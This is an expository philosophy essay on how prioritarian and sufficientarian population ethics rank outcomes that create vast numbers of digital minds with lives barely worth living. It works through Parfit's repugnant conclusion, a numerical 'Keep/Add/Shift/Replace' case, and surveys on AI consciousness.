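# Prioritarian and sufficientarian population ethics and the creation of low-welfare digital minds

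## The question, the terms and a worked case

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different individuals, or different numbers of them, exist. Its usual examples concern humans, such as whether a country does better to grow if growth leaves everyone somewhat worse off, or whether one more happy child makes the world better. The same questions arise for digital minds, which are minds run on computer hardware. The discussion assumes, for the sake of argument, that such minds have welfare, meaning that their lives can go well or badly for them. Whether any computer system has welfare is a separate question.

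Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds with far stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. One source of such claims they identify is the vast benefits that mass-produced minds could enjoy collectively. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that we should probably create such minds, on views that count adding happy people as good. This conclusion is easier to accept if each new mind would have a splendid life than if each life would be only just worth living and the case for creating them rested entirely on their number.

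Total utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if its sum of welfare is larger, favours creating digital minds with lives barely worth living if there are enough of them, even if humans lose a great deal of welfare as a result. Two of its main rivals are prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off, and sufficientarianism, which gives precedence to people who have less than enough. It is less clear than it may seem whether these views count against creating such minds, partly because philosophers developed both mainly for choices in which the same people exist whatever happens.

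### Welfare levels, populations and rankings

A welfare level measures how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for its subject, and a life below zero is bad. A low-welfare or marginal mind has a level that is positive but close to zero. Its life is by definition worth living, so objections to creating minds that suffer do not apply to it.

Adding such numbers together makes sense only if a unit is the same size at every level of welfare. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a lecture he gave in 1991, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit insists that someone who rises from 99 to 100 benefits as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. The units measure welfare rather than money, so they already reflect the fact that a given sum usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. They may cover health, length of life or education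 as well as pleasure. Parfit also warns that such figures are misleadingly precise, because real differences in how well off people are cannot be that exact.

In a fixed-population case, the same individuals exist in every possible outcome. In a variable-population case, the outcomes contain different individuals or different numbers of them. Parfit's lecture considers only fixed-population cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), he once suggested "quarantining" comparisons between populations of different sizes, and in 2012 he wrote that prioritarianism does not apply where different people would exist in the different outcomes. The entry still works out what the view implies for such cases. It takes the relevant population to be all human persons and leaves the extension to animals for future research. Applying prioritarianism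 to the creation of digital minds therefore extends it in two ways, to variable-population cases and to a new kind of subject.

The verdicts below all rank outcomes, which is different from deciding what one must do. The encyclopedia likewise treats prioritarianism as a ranking of possible worlds from worse to better. A duty to bring about the best world follows only if one adds consequentialism, the doctrine that the right choice is the one with the best outcome. Someone can agree that a world with a billion more digital minds would be better and still deny that anyone has to build it, perhaps because building it would violate somebody's rights. Parfit also allows for a version of his view that concerns only what we ought to do, not which outcomes are better.

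### Utilitarian and prioritarian sums

Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the welfare levels of the individuals in an outcome. Total utilitarianism scores the outcome by the plain sum:

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ

Under utilitarianism, the outcome with the higher total welfare is better, however the welfare is spread. Parfit begins his move away from this view with an example from Thomas Nagel, who imagines having two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. Nagel can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the other could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain much more from the suburb than the other would from the city. In Parfit's figures, the suburb puts the healthy child at 25 and the other at 9, while the city puts them at 20 and 10. The sums are 34 and 30, so utilitarianism favours the suburb. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second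 child, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this urgency, and he called choosing the city an egalitarian decision.

Parfit distinguished two ideas here. An egalitarian in his strict sense holds that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. This belief faces what he named the Levelling Down Objection. If a disaster made the sighted blind and helped nobody, it would remove an inequality, so the egalitarian must say that the world had become better in one respect. The second idea avoids this objection. Parfit called it the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He compares the badly off to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody stood lower down. Similarly, a benefit to a badly off person has extra weight because of that person's own level of well-being, whether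 or not anyone else is better off.

Parfit gave no formula, though he did write that utility has diminishing marginal moral importance. The version now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, passes each welfare level through a weighting function g before adding:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₘ)

The function must be strictly increasing, so that more welfare for someone is always an improvement if nobody loses. It must also be strictly concave, so that each further unit counts for less than the one before. The usual example is the square root, on which a rise from 1 to 4 adds as much moral value (1) as a rise from 81 to 100, though the second benefit is more than six times as large. Transferring welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one therefore always improves the outcome if the gap between them narrows and no welfare is lost, whereas under total utilitarianism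 the same transfer makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

How much priority the worse off get depends on the function, and prioritarianism does not specify which one to use. In the case of Nagel's children, the choice of function changes which option ranks higher. The square roots of Parfit's figures add up to 8.00 for the suburb and about 7.63 for the city, so a square-root prioritarian agrees with the utilitarian. A much more sharply curved function, such as minus one divided by the welfare level, ranks the city slightly higher (−0.1500 against −0.1511). Parfit expected something like this. He held that sufficiently large benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off, and that what counts as sufficient can be settled only by judgement. The square root is convenient for cases where lives are added because it turns zero into zero, so a life that is neither good nor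 bad for its subject contributes nothing to the score.

### Sufficientarian scores

Sufficientarians think that what matters most is whether people have enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a ranking, based on work by the philosopher Roger Crisp, that gives each outcome two scores. For the primary score, we count every welfare level above the threshold as if it were at the threshold, apply a concave function g to each of the resulting numbers, and add the results. For the secondary score, we count every level below the threshold as if it were at the threshold and add the resulting numbers without weighting them. The outcome with the higher primary score is better, and the secondary scores are used only to break ties.

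Suppose the threshold is 50, and one person is at 40 while a million others are at 90. Raising the one person to 41 improves the primary score, but raising the million to 190 doesn't change it. The one-unit gain therefore takes precedence, and would do so however many people were at 90. Philosophers call this strict precedence lexical priority. The ranking matches prioritarianism among people who are all below the threshold and utilitarianism among people who are all above it, so one person at 60 and another at 120 is as good as two people at 90. Crisp places the threshold at the level above which we no longer feel compassion. The idea is that we feel for the poor but feel no comparable pull to favour the rich over the super-rich.

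This formula is also stated for a fixed population, and sufficientarians have proposed other formulas. The choice among them matters a good deal when an option adds people who would fall below the threshold, as digital minds with lives barely worth living presumably would.

A sufficiency threshold, written θ, is the welfare level below which a life counts as having less than enough. A critical level, written c, is the welfare level at which adding a life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. A theory can set the two at different values, though they are easy to confuse. For example, one may think that a person at welfare level 10 has far less than enough and still think it good that this person exists. Total utilitarianism has a critical level of zero and no sufficiency threshold.

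### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to total utilitarianism in population ethics is also Parfit's. Arrhenius (2013), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, gives the original statement from Parfit's 1984 book: for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. Total utilitarianism implies this because a small positive number, added enough times, exceeds any fixed sum. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, compares the larger population, which he calls Z, to a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop of milk but together hold more than any smaller collection of full ones.

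Nobody in Z suffers, but their lives contain only what Parfit calls "muzak and potatoes". He finds it hard to believe that such a world could be better than one with ten billion excellent lives, for two reasons. Each life in Z is barely worth living, and most of the good things in life have disappeared. To separate these reasons, he imagines another Z, in which everyone has one of the best experiences or activities once in their life and muzak and potatoes the rest of the time. He still finds the preference for Z hard to believe, but less repugnant. Part of the objection is therefore about the loss of certain kinds of experience and activity from the world, which a list of welfare levels would not show.

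Some defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion reply that people recoil from it only because they cannot picture very large numbers. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, answers that we don't need to picture the number to understand the belief that no number of such lives would be enough. He also revises his picture of Z, because human beings reduced to muzak and potatoes would not all have lives just above zero. Some would compose poems in their heads and live fairly well, and others would find such a life worse than nothing. He therefore asks the reader to imagine beings psychologically much simpler than humans, with slight pleasures like those of a lizard basking in the sun. He also describes a Z whose inhabitants live for a single happy day or one ecstatic hour, which he finds significantly less repugnant. A digital mind at a low welfare level might fit either description,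 as a simple mind that runs for decades or a rich one that someone switches off after an hour, and the formulas above treat the two alike.

Parfit wrote in 1986 that the world's limited resources would prevent anyone from producing Z in practice, but he called this "merely technically impossible" and thought Z was still a valid test of a moral principle. He also compared Z with the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, a single being that gains more happiness from any resource than everyone else would lose by giving it up. Parfit set the monster aside because no one can imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as ours. Z would also require everyone else's resources, but because of the number of lives it contains, each of which is easy enough to imagine. If hardware can support large numbers of minds cheaply, the technical obstacle on which Parfit relied may not last.

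Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that every plausible ranking of populations implies the repugnant conclusion, including those that other writers say avoid it, so it is a mistake to require a theory to avoid it. Their argument bears on how much the conclusion should count against any one view. The alternatives also have other problems. Some imply the super-repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population is better even though its total welfare is smaller. Others imply the sadistic conclusion, that adding some lives of negative welfare can be better than adding some of positive welfare.

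### The standard case

A small example, not taken from any published work, lets us compare the views one rule at a time. It has four outcomes, and in each the digital minds have a welfare level of 1.

| Outcome | Humans | Digital minds | Sum of welfare | Total utilitarian verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1,000 at 100 | none | 100,000 | the baseline |
| Add | 1,000 at 100 | n at 1 | 100,000 + n | always better than Keep |
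| Shift | 1,000 at 64 | n at 1 | 64,000 + n | better than Keep when n exceeds 36,000 |
| Replace | none | N at 1 | N | better than Keep when N exceeds 100,000 |

Add makes no one worse off. The humans live exactly as they would have otherwise, and the digital minds are additional. A view that ranks Add below Keep must therefore do so because of something about the extra lives themselves or about the pattern they create.

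In Shift, each of the thousand humans loses 36 units of welfare, perhaps because the computers take electricity, land or money that humans would otherwise have used. The humans still have good lives at 64, but their combined loss is 36,000. Each digital mind contributes 1, so 36,000 minds offset the loss and 36,001 produce a net gain. For any given n, total utilitarianism prefers Add to Shift by 36,000 units, so Shift becomes a serious option only where the minds cannot be created without making the humans worse off.

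Replace is a small-scale version of the repugnant conclusion. The comparison is between a future in which these thousand humans come to exist and one in which they never do and digital minds exist instead. Replace does not involve killing the humans, because the unit is whole lives, and humans who died early would still belong to the outcome with whatever welfare they had had. A hundred digital minds add as much to total welfare as one human, so any number above 100,000 gives Replace the higher total. For Parfit's ten billion people, all at 100, it would take more than a trillion.

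The case rests on three assumptions, each open to dispute. The first is that all minds share a single welfare scale, on which 1 unit means the same for a human and for a program. Without such a scale the sums in the table have no meaning, and nobody has a method for placing a digital mind on one. The second is that the theories apply to whole lives. Parfit considers giving priority instead to people who are worse off at a particular time, or to those with the most urgent needs, but sets both aside for simplicity. If someone pauses, restarts or edits a digital mind, it might be hard to say where one life ends and the next begins. The third is that each running copy counts as a separate mind with its own welfare level. If a thousand identical copies amounted to one mind, then n and N would count only the distinct minds, and mass-producing a single design would add very little.

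The numbers are illustrative. The welfare levels of 100 for a human life and 1 for a digital one are not measurements, and the example uses 100 and 64 because their square roots are whole numbers. The break-even points depend on these choices. If the digital minds were at 0.1 instead of 1, breaking even under total utilitarianism would take ten times as many of them, and at any level above zero some finite number would still be enough.

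## How large numbers of low-welfare digital minds could come to exist

In the standard case, digital minds exist in large numbers and have a welfare level of 1 by stipulation. In practice, the number and the level would have different causes. Some of the mechanisms that Shulman and Bostrom describe could produce many minds whose lives are barely worth living.

### Copying, wages and turnover

Software can be copied quickly and exactly, so anyone with one digital mind and spare hardware can make many. Companies can keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think the number of digital minds could grow exponentially, or faster, until some other constraint stopped it. Population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime.

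Growth in the number of digital minds pushes down wages. If a digital mind earns more than it costs to run, running another copy is profitable, and each new copy competes for the same work. Wages stop falling when they reach the cost of running one more mind, a level Shulman and Bostrom call machine subsistence. That wage might be too low to keep a human alive, or even to keep an obsolete digital mind running.

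Obsolete minds would also be easy to replace. A company that deletes one can immediately start a copy of the newest version, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce and can't yet work. If the newer mind earns more on the same hardware, the company has a steady commercial reason to delete the older one. Shulman and Bostrom expect that ordinary software practice, applied to digital minds, could lead to extremely large numbers of short lives. The minds would be psychologically mature and able to run for a very long time, but most would run only briefly unless somebody paid for more time.

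Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, doubts that hardware will be the main limit on the number of digital minds, at least before 2050. He expects people to build them to meet human needs, so there would be very large numbers only if fewer couldn't meet those needs, or if extra minds cost so little that nobody minded the excess. Even so, he thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% interval that spans several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they would have welfare. The most numerous kinds in his projections, which include participants in simulations, would probably lack robust, continuous lives, and they are numerous partly because each exists only briefly or from time to time.

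If many of these minds were copies of one another, it is also disputed whether each would add value. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines choosing between running one person's emulated life N times and running the lives of N different people once each. On the view he calls replication futility, repeating a life adds nothing to the value of living it once. A weaker view, replication inferiority, holds that N repetitions are worth less than N different lives. Kent finds the weaker intuition hard to escape, and he argues that a few trivial differences between the copies couldn't restore much of the lost value. However, his emulations are sealed off from the world and run identically from start to finish. His argument applies less clearly to copies that did different jobs for different people, because they would soon have different lives.

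### Tiny minds and the rebugnant conclusion

Aside from commercial pressure, someone might also create low-welfare minds to produce as much welfare as possible from a fixed stock of resources, depending on how welfare varies with the size of a mind. Shulman and Bostrom consider minds ranging from tiny insect-like ones to superintelligences with more computational throughput than today's whole human population. Larger minds use more resources and presumably have a greater capacity for welfare, but the two may not rise at the same rate. The greatest total welfare comes from vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than resource use, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster.

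Shulman and Bostrom state this in words, but a simple formula shows why it holds. Suppose that a mind costing k units of resources has a welfare level of kᵃ, where a is some positive number. A budget of B units pays for B/k such minds, whose combined welfare is:

(B/k) × kᵃ = B × kᵃ⁻¹

When a is less than 1, this total grows as k shrinks. If a is ½, for example, a mind at level 100 requires 10,000 units of resources and a mind at level 1 requires one unit. The resources that support one mind at level 100 could instead support 10,000 minds at level 1, with a hundred times the total welfare. If a is 2, a mind at level 100 requires only 10 units, which could instead support ten minds at level 1, with a total welfare of just 10.

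Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, since that would need a threshold or kink near human size in how welfare scales with resources. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, efficiency favours shrinking minds until they are barely able to have welfare. How small that is depends on the correct theory of consciousness, and Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories precise enough to apply to computers seem to allow extremely minimal systems to be conscious. They add that, on the same assumption, insects may already have a greater total capacity for welfare than humans.

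In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) considers insects. He assumes classical utilitarianism, on which we ought to produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. Suppose we must choose between a small future population of humans and a large one of ants. Each ant would have much less pleasure than a human, but the ants would have more in total. Utilitarianism then implies that, other things being equal, we should create the ants. Sebo calls this the rebugnant conclusion. Like the standard case, his example replaces one kind of being with another, whereas Parfit's original example compares two populations of people.

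One could escape the conclusion by denying that human and ant welfare are comparable, that more total pleasure makes a world better, or that we must bring about the best world. Sebo thinks it is better to accept the conclusion in principle, though he doubts that it requires us to prioritize creating insects any time soon. We know little about how to make insects' lives good, especially as many species produce large numbers of offspring that mostly die young. The number of beings who can live well in the distant future also depends heavily on human survival. Sebo adds that anyone who accepts a duty to help others, or to avoid harming them, must decide how to weigh a few large animals against many small ones, whether or not they are utilitarian.

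Sebo extends the argument to AI systems more tentatively. If humanity lasts long enough to spread beyond Earth, it could build space stations and make other planets habitable for humans and animals, or it could build large solar-powered networks of artificial minds that feel pleasure. He thinks the networks could plausibly support a much larger population, with much better outcomes for its members. Whether this is a rebugnant conclusion depends on the minds' capacity for welfare. They might have less than biological minds, in which case their number would have to make up the difference, or they might have as much or more.

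These minds might also have no welfare at all. Sebo uses the term "Pascal's bugging" for the result that a large enough population can outweigh a smaller one in expectation even if its members are very unlikely to be sentient. The expected total is the number of minds multiplied by the probability that they have welfare and by the level they would have if they did. At 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million, which is one of the probabilities Sebo mentions, it would take more than ten trillion possible minds at level 1 to exceed the 100,000 units of welfare in Keep. Someone could therefore favour creating such minds while being almost certain that they would feel nothing. Sebo notes that one can resist this by ignoring extremely small probabilities, which changes the theory of decision under uncertainty but not the ranking of populations.

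### Four ways for a life to be barely worth living

Lives at a welfare level of 1 can differ in ways that affect what anyone could do to improve them. A mind with a small capacity for welfare, like the tiny minds above, may be doing as well as it can. Extra electricity or a longer run might raise its welfare a little, but only turning it into another kind of mind would bring it near the level of a flourishing human.

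A short life can have low total welfare even if every moment of it is good. Suppose a human gains welfare at a steady rate over 80 years and ends with a lifetime total of 100. A digital mind gaining welfare at the same rate would reach level 1 in under ten months of experienced time. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and they hold that experienced time is what counts. At a thousand times human speed, ten months of experience would take about seven hours. Minds that companies create each morning and delete each evening could therefore end up at roughly level 1 without a bad moment in their lives. They would also lose a great deal by being deleted, since they could have gone on living, and Shulman and Bostrom think this loss could give them an especially strong claim to resources.

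A digital mind on a subsistence wage is not necessarily deprived. Shulman and Bostrom stress that digital minds could live well on very little, because they need no housing and do not fall ill or age. In their example, the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. Competition would lower welfare only where protecting it reduced the owner's profits, for example by requiring idle time or gentler training. Competition could even raise welfare. Some experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) thought that happier digital minds might be more productive or easier to sell. Others expected companies to design for usefulness and obedience, neglect welfare, and give many of the minds monotonous work.

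A life may also have low welfare because it contains a great deal of good and almost as much bad. A mind with 500 units of good experience and 499 of bad is at level 1, the same as a simple mind with one unit of mild pleasure and no pain. If we had underestimated the first mind's bad experience by 1%, its true level would be about −4, whereas a 1% error about the simple mind would hardly matter. Trying to create billions of mixed lives just above zero would therefore carry a serious risk of creating billions just below it. Some of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey worried that training by reward and punishment could be intensely unpleasant, which is one way such a mixture could arise.

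Digital minds could also have very high welfare, which is the possibility that Shulman and Bostrom emphasise. Evolution gave humans boredom, tolerance and a good deal of unavoidable pain because these helped our ancestors to reproduce, but designers could leave them out. They might also create minds with pleasures as intense as the worst human pain, or with preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. On several theories of well-being, a digital mind could have a far better life than any human while using fewer resources. The standard case of many low-welfare minds applies if designers can't create such minds, don't try to, or find that many small minds give more welfare for the same resources.

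### Evidence and forecasts

Most researchers who have assessed current AI systems do not think the systems have shown decisive signs of welfare. Shiller writes that current systems could matter morally for their own sake only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines evidence from several perspectives on consciousness and finds that it weighs against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, though not decisively. The evidence against consciousness is much stronger for ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, while the model's results strongly favour consciousness in chickens. Some developers already take precautions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the AI company Anthropic published a welfare assessment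 with its Opus 4 model and lets some models end persistently abusive conversations, in case their welfare matters.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. It defines subjective experience as having a point of view from which one perceives things and has feelings such as pleasure and pain. The researchers' median estimate of the probability that an AI system already had subjective experience was 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's median estimates were 5%, 30% and 60%.

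Caviola and Saad put more detailed questions to a smaller group of 67 people in February and March 2025, most of them specialists in digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy or related fields. The median participant thought it 90% likely that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle and 73% likely that someone will eventually create one. The median probability that this will happen was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The median probability for 2040 was about 50% among specialists in digital minds and 15% among professional forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters.

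Survey participants also estimated how many years after the first digital mind the "collective welfare capacity" of all digital minds would match that of various numbers of humans. They had to assume that the first one would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimates were five years to match a billion humans and ten years to match a trillion, but a minority expected it to take centuries or never happen. Welfare capacity is how much a mind can benefit or suffer, so these estimates don't measure how well the minds would live. Most participants expected digital minds' total welfare to be roughly neutral or positive ten years after the first one, and 20% expected it to be negative.

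These forecasts exclude the small-capacity minds in the argument above. Caviola and Saad told participants to count only minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human, to avoid disagreements about large populations of minds with very little capacity. One participant objected that minds with less capacity would probably come first and multiply so fast that, within a year or two, their combined welfare capacity would be comparable to humanity's.

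## Why weighting the worse off favours creating many low-welfare minds

When applied to outcomes with different populations, the standard prioritarian formula favours creating vast numbers of digital minds with lives barely worth living more strongly than total utilitarianism does. It takes fewer of these minds to outweigh a given loss to humans, and giving more priority to the worse off usually lowers the number further. This may be surprising, because prioritarians deny that only the sum of welfare matters, and the sum is what makes creating such minds look attractive.

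### Why the break-even points fall

Suppose the weighting function is the square root, and we add up the weighted welfare of everyone who exists in each outcome of the standard case. In Keep, each of the thousand humans contributes 10, so the score is 10,000. Each digital mind contributes 1. Add therefore scores 10,000 + n, which is better than Keep whatever n is, as it is under total utilitarianism. In Shift, the humans contribute 8 each, so the score is 8,000 + n. This beats Keep once n exceeds 2,000, compared with 36,000 under total utilitarianism. Replace scores N and beats Keep once N exceeds 10,000, compared with 100,000 under total utilitarianism.

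These figures depend on the square root, but any concave function lowers both break-even points as long as g(0) = 0, meaning that a life neither good nor bad for its subject adds nothing to the score. If g is concave, its value at a weighted average of two welfare levels is at least the same weighted average of its values at those levels. Level 1 lies one hundredth of the way from 0 to 100, so:

g(1) ≥ 0.99 × g(0) + 0.01 × g(100) = g(100)/100

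It follows that g(1)/g(100) is at least 1/100. A mind at level 1 counts for exactly one hundredth of a human at level 100 under total utilitarianism, and for more than that under prioritarianism, because strict concavity makes the inequality strict. So under prioritarianism, Replace breaks even at 1,000 × g(100)/g(1) minds, which is fewer than 100,000.

The argument for Shift is similar. Each human loses the 36 units between 64 and 100, where the curve is relatively flat, while each digital mind gains the unit between 0 and 1, where the curve is steepest. Each human's loss therefore counts for less than 36 times a digital mind's gain, so it takes fewer than 36,000 minds to make up for the total loss.

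| Weighting function g(w) | Shift beats Keep when n exceeds | Replace beats Keep when N exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| w (total utilitarianism) | 36,000 | 100,000 |
| Square root of w | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| ln(1 + w) | about 636 | about 6,658 |
| Tenth root of w | about 69 | about 1,585 |

With still higher roots, the figure for Shift approaches zero and the figure for Replace approaches 1,000. The Replace figure always stays above 1,000 because g is increasing, so a human at 100 counts for more than a mind at 1. But a prioritarian who gives extreme priority to the worse off must count the human and the mind almost equally, so stronger priority gives humans less protection in this comparison.

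The logarithm in the table bends more sharply than the square root at levels above 1 but less sharply below, so either function can give the lower break-even number. If the digital minds were at 0.01, Replace would break even at 100,000 minds with the square root, about 464,000 with the logarithm and ten million under total utilitarianism.

Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, explains the result by dividing the welfare of a whole life into units, each with slightly less moral value than the one before. Ten units therefore add more value if they make up a new life than if they go to someone whose welfare is already positive. If welfare is scored by its square root, a new life at 10 adds about 3.16, while raising a human from 100 to 110 adds about 0.49. Holtug stresses that the formula gives possible people no special status. It depends only on how well or badly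 off someone is, and a new life starts from zero.

Digital minds that already exist lose out in the same way. Two minds at level 1 score 2, while one mind at level 2 scores about 1.41. If both options take the same resources, it is better on this view to create a second marginal mind than to double the welfare of the first. That is an odd result for a view originally meant to direct benefits to the badly off. One could object that nobody is badly off by not existing, so creating someone does not answer anyone's claim to priority. Holtug thinks people can benefit from coming into existence, but he notes that the formula doesn't require this. It only adds up the weighted welfare in each outcome.

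Prioritarianism also widens the range of cases in which it is best to spend a fixed budget on tiny minds. Suppose again that a mind costing k units of resources has a welfare level of kᵃ, so that total utilitarianism favours tiny minds when a is less than 1. With the square root, the score from a budget of B units is:

(B/k) × k^(a/2) = B × k^(a/2 − 1)

This grows as k shrinks whenever a is less than 2. If a is between 1 and 2, bigger minds produce more welfare from the same resources, but smaller ones still give a higher prioritarian sum. For example, if a is 1.5, a mind at welfare level 100 needs about 21.5 units of resources. The same resources would support about 21 minds at level 1, with roughly a fifth of the total welfare but more than twice the prioritarian sum.

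### More lives and less welfare

With the square root, Replace is better than Keep when it contains 10,001 digital minds, although their total welfare is 10,001, about a tenth of the humans' total in Keep. Holtug shows that prioritarianism implies the super-repugnant conclusion, of which this is a small instance. Total utilitarianism implies the ordinary repugnant conclusion but not this one, since it never ranks an outcome with less total welfare above one with more. Shift with 2,001 minds also has a higher prioritarian score than Keep, although every human is worse off and total welfare is about a third lower.

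The slope of g at zero determines how little welfare the larger population needs. The square root is infinitely steep there, so spreading a fixed amount of welfare over more and more lives raises the score without limit. If N minds share a single unit of welfare equally, each is at 1/N and the total score is the square root of N. More than a hundred million such minds would outrank the thousand humans in Keep, although their combined welfare would equal that of one mind at level 1. With the logarithm, ln(1 + w) is never greater than w, so Replace must contain more than about 4,615 units of welfare to beat Keep, however thinly they are spread.

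One reply is that no theory should have to avoid such conclusions because, as Budolfson and Spears argue, every plausible ranking of populations implies the repugnant conclusion. That may excuse prioritarianism for implying the repugnant conclusion at all, but it does less to answer the complaint that prioritarians would accept far fewer marginal minds, with far less welfare, in exchange for the same humans.

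Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, argues that the simplest formulation of prioritarianism is untenable for variable populations and proposes several revisions that he considers more promising. Holtug once thought total utilitarianism more plausible than prioritarianism in population ethics, though not in general. He later called this a mistake, mainly because of what prioritarianism implies about bad lives. He adds that prioritarians can also adopt the usual modifications of utilitarianism, such as ranking populations by their average or setting a critical level, although he finds none of them particularly plausible.

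### What adding a constant to g changes

The proof above assumes that g(0) = 0. This is a convention when every outcome has the same number of people. If that number is a thousand, replacing g(w) with g(w) + 5 adds 5,000 to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the number of people varies between outcomes, the same change adds 5 for each person, so it favours outcomes with more people.

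Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. If g(w) = √w − 1, a life at level 1 contributes nothing, so Keep scores 9,000, Shift scores 7,000 and Replace scores zero, however many digital minds there are. If we subtract 2 instead, each mind at level 1 contributes −1, so even Add is worse than Keep. The constant therefore sets the critical level, which is the welfare level at which g equals zero and above which an added life improves the world. The critical level is 1 when we subtract 1 and 4 when we subtract 2.

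Priority for the worse off does not settle the choice of constant. Adler (2012), who defends a prioritarian formula for policies that affect future generations, requires only that g be strictly increasing and strictly concave, and adding a constant changes neither property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy characterises prioritarianism by three principles for comparing outcomes with the same members: a transfer that narrows the gap between a better-off and a worse-off person is an improvement, the welfare levels of unaffected people make no difference to a ranking, and sufficiently small changes in welfare never reverse a ranking. Given some standard background assumptions, a ranking that satisfies all three must be prioritarian. But the constant does not affect comparisons between outcomes with the same members, so someone can accept every prioritarian judgement about those outcomes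 and still have no view on whether a mind at level 1 is worth adding.

A prioritarian can therefore count such minds against an outcome, but needs a further reason to set the critical level above zero. Concern for the worse off doesn't supply an obvious one, since the digital minds have lives worth living and their existence in Add makes nobody worse off.

### Refusing to add up across different populations

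Prioritarians could instead follow Parfit and confine their view to outcomes in which the same people exist. They would then have no weighted sum to apply to Keep and Replace. Francis (2022) argues in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* that this restriction does not solve the problem.

Francis objects that prioritarianism is less plausible when the populations differ in size. Prioritarians plausibly think it better for ten people to have 49 units of welfare each than for five to have 100 each and the other five nothing. It is much less plausible that ten people at 49 would be better than five people at 100 with nobody else in existence. The smaller population has more total welfare, everyone in it is equally well off, and each member is better off than anyone in the larger one. Francis calls the view that the larger population can be better the "desirability of welfare diffusion",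 a phrase he takes from the philosopher Ingmar Persson. Adding up the square roots of each person's welfare gives 70 for the ten people and 50 for the five, so the plain sum ranks the larger population higher.

Francis allows that prioritarians need not use the plain sum and can deny that creating someone makes that person better off. His argument needs only Mere Addition, the principle that adding lives worth living does not make an outcome worse, which is weaker than the claim that it makes the outcome better. He also assumes that betterness is transitive, so if outcome A is better than B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is better than C. His simplest proof starts with one person at welfare level 100 and ends with two people at about 50.

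The same steps work in the standard case for a prioritarian who applies the square root only when comparing outcomes with the same members. Suppose we add 2,100 digital minds to Keep, each at a welfare level of 0.0001. By Mere Addition, the new outcome is not worse than Keep. Suppose we then lower the humans from 100 to 64 and raise the digital minds to 1, which gives Shift with 2,100 minds. The members stay the same in this second step, so the square root applies, and the score rises from 10,021 to 10,100. Shift is therefore better than the intermediate outcome. Keep therefore cannot be at least as good as Shift, because it would then be better than the intermediate outcome, which contradicts Mere Addition.

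So this prioritarian cannot say that Keep is at least as good as Shift, even though Shift contains about a third less welfare and makes every human worse off. She could still call the two incomparable instead of ranking Shift higher, but Francis thinks that is not much more plausible in such cases.

Denying Mere Addition would block the argument, and egalitarians have a reason to deny it, since adding a badly off person to a well-off population creates inequality. Francis thinks prioritarians can't use this reason, because they care about how well off each person is in absolute terms. He also argues that caring about absolute welfare supports ignoring unaffected people when we compare any two populations, including ones of different sizes. If adding a life at some positive welfare level ever made things worse, it would then do so no matter who else existed.

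Suppose that adding a mind at level 1 always makes things worse. Then one person slightly below zero would be better than the same person plus a mind at level 1. Two people slightly above zero would surely be better than one person slightly below it. By transitivity, those two would also be better than one person slightly below zero and a mind at level 1. So raising one life from just below zero to just above it would outweigh another's loss of almost a whole unit, however small the gain. Most prioritarians reject such absolute priority.

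Someone who sets a critical level above zero can reject one step of the argument, because she may think two lives barely worth living are worse than one slightly bad life. Francis replies that even she should accept a weaker principle, that adding sufficiently good lives doesn't make things worse, and that welfare diffusion then reappears at a higher level. For example, prioritarians will presumably prefer two people at 500 to one at 1,001 and another at 100. If adding the person at 100 doesn't make things worse, they cannot hold that one person at 1,001 is at least as good as two at 500. A critical level may therefore rule out creating digital minds with lives barely worth living without ruling out spreading less welfare over more minds with good lives.

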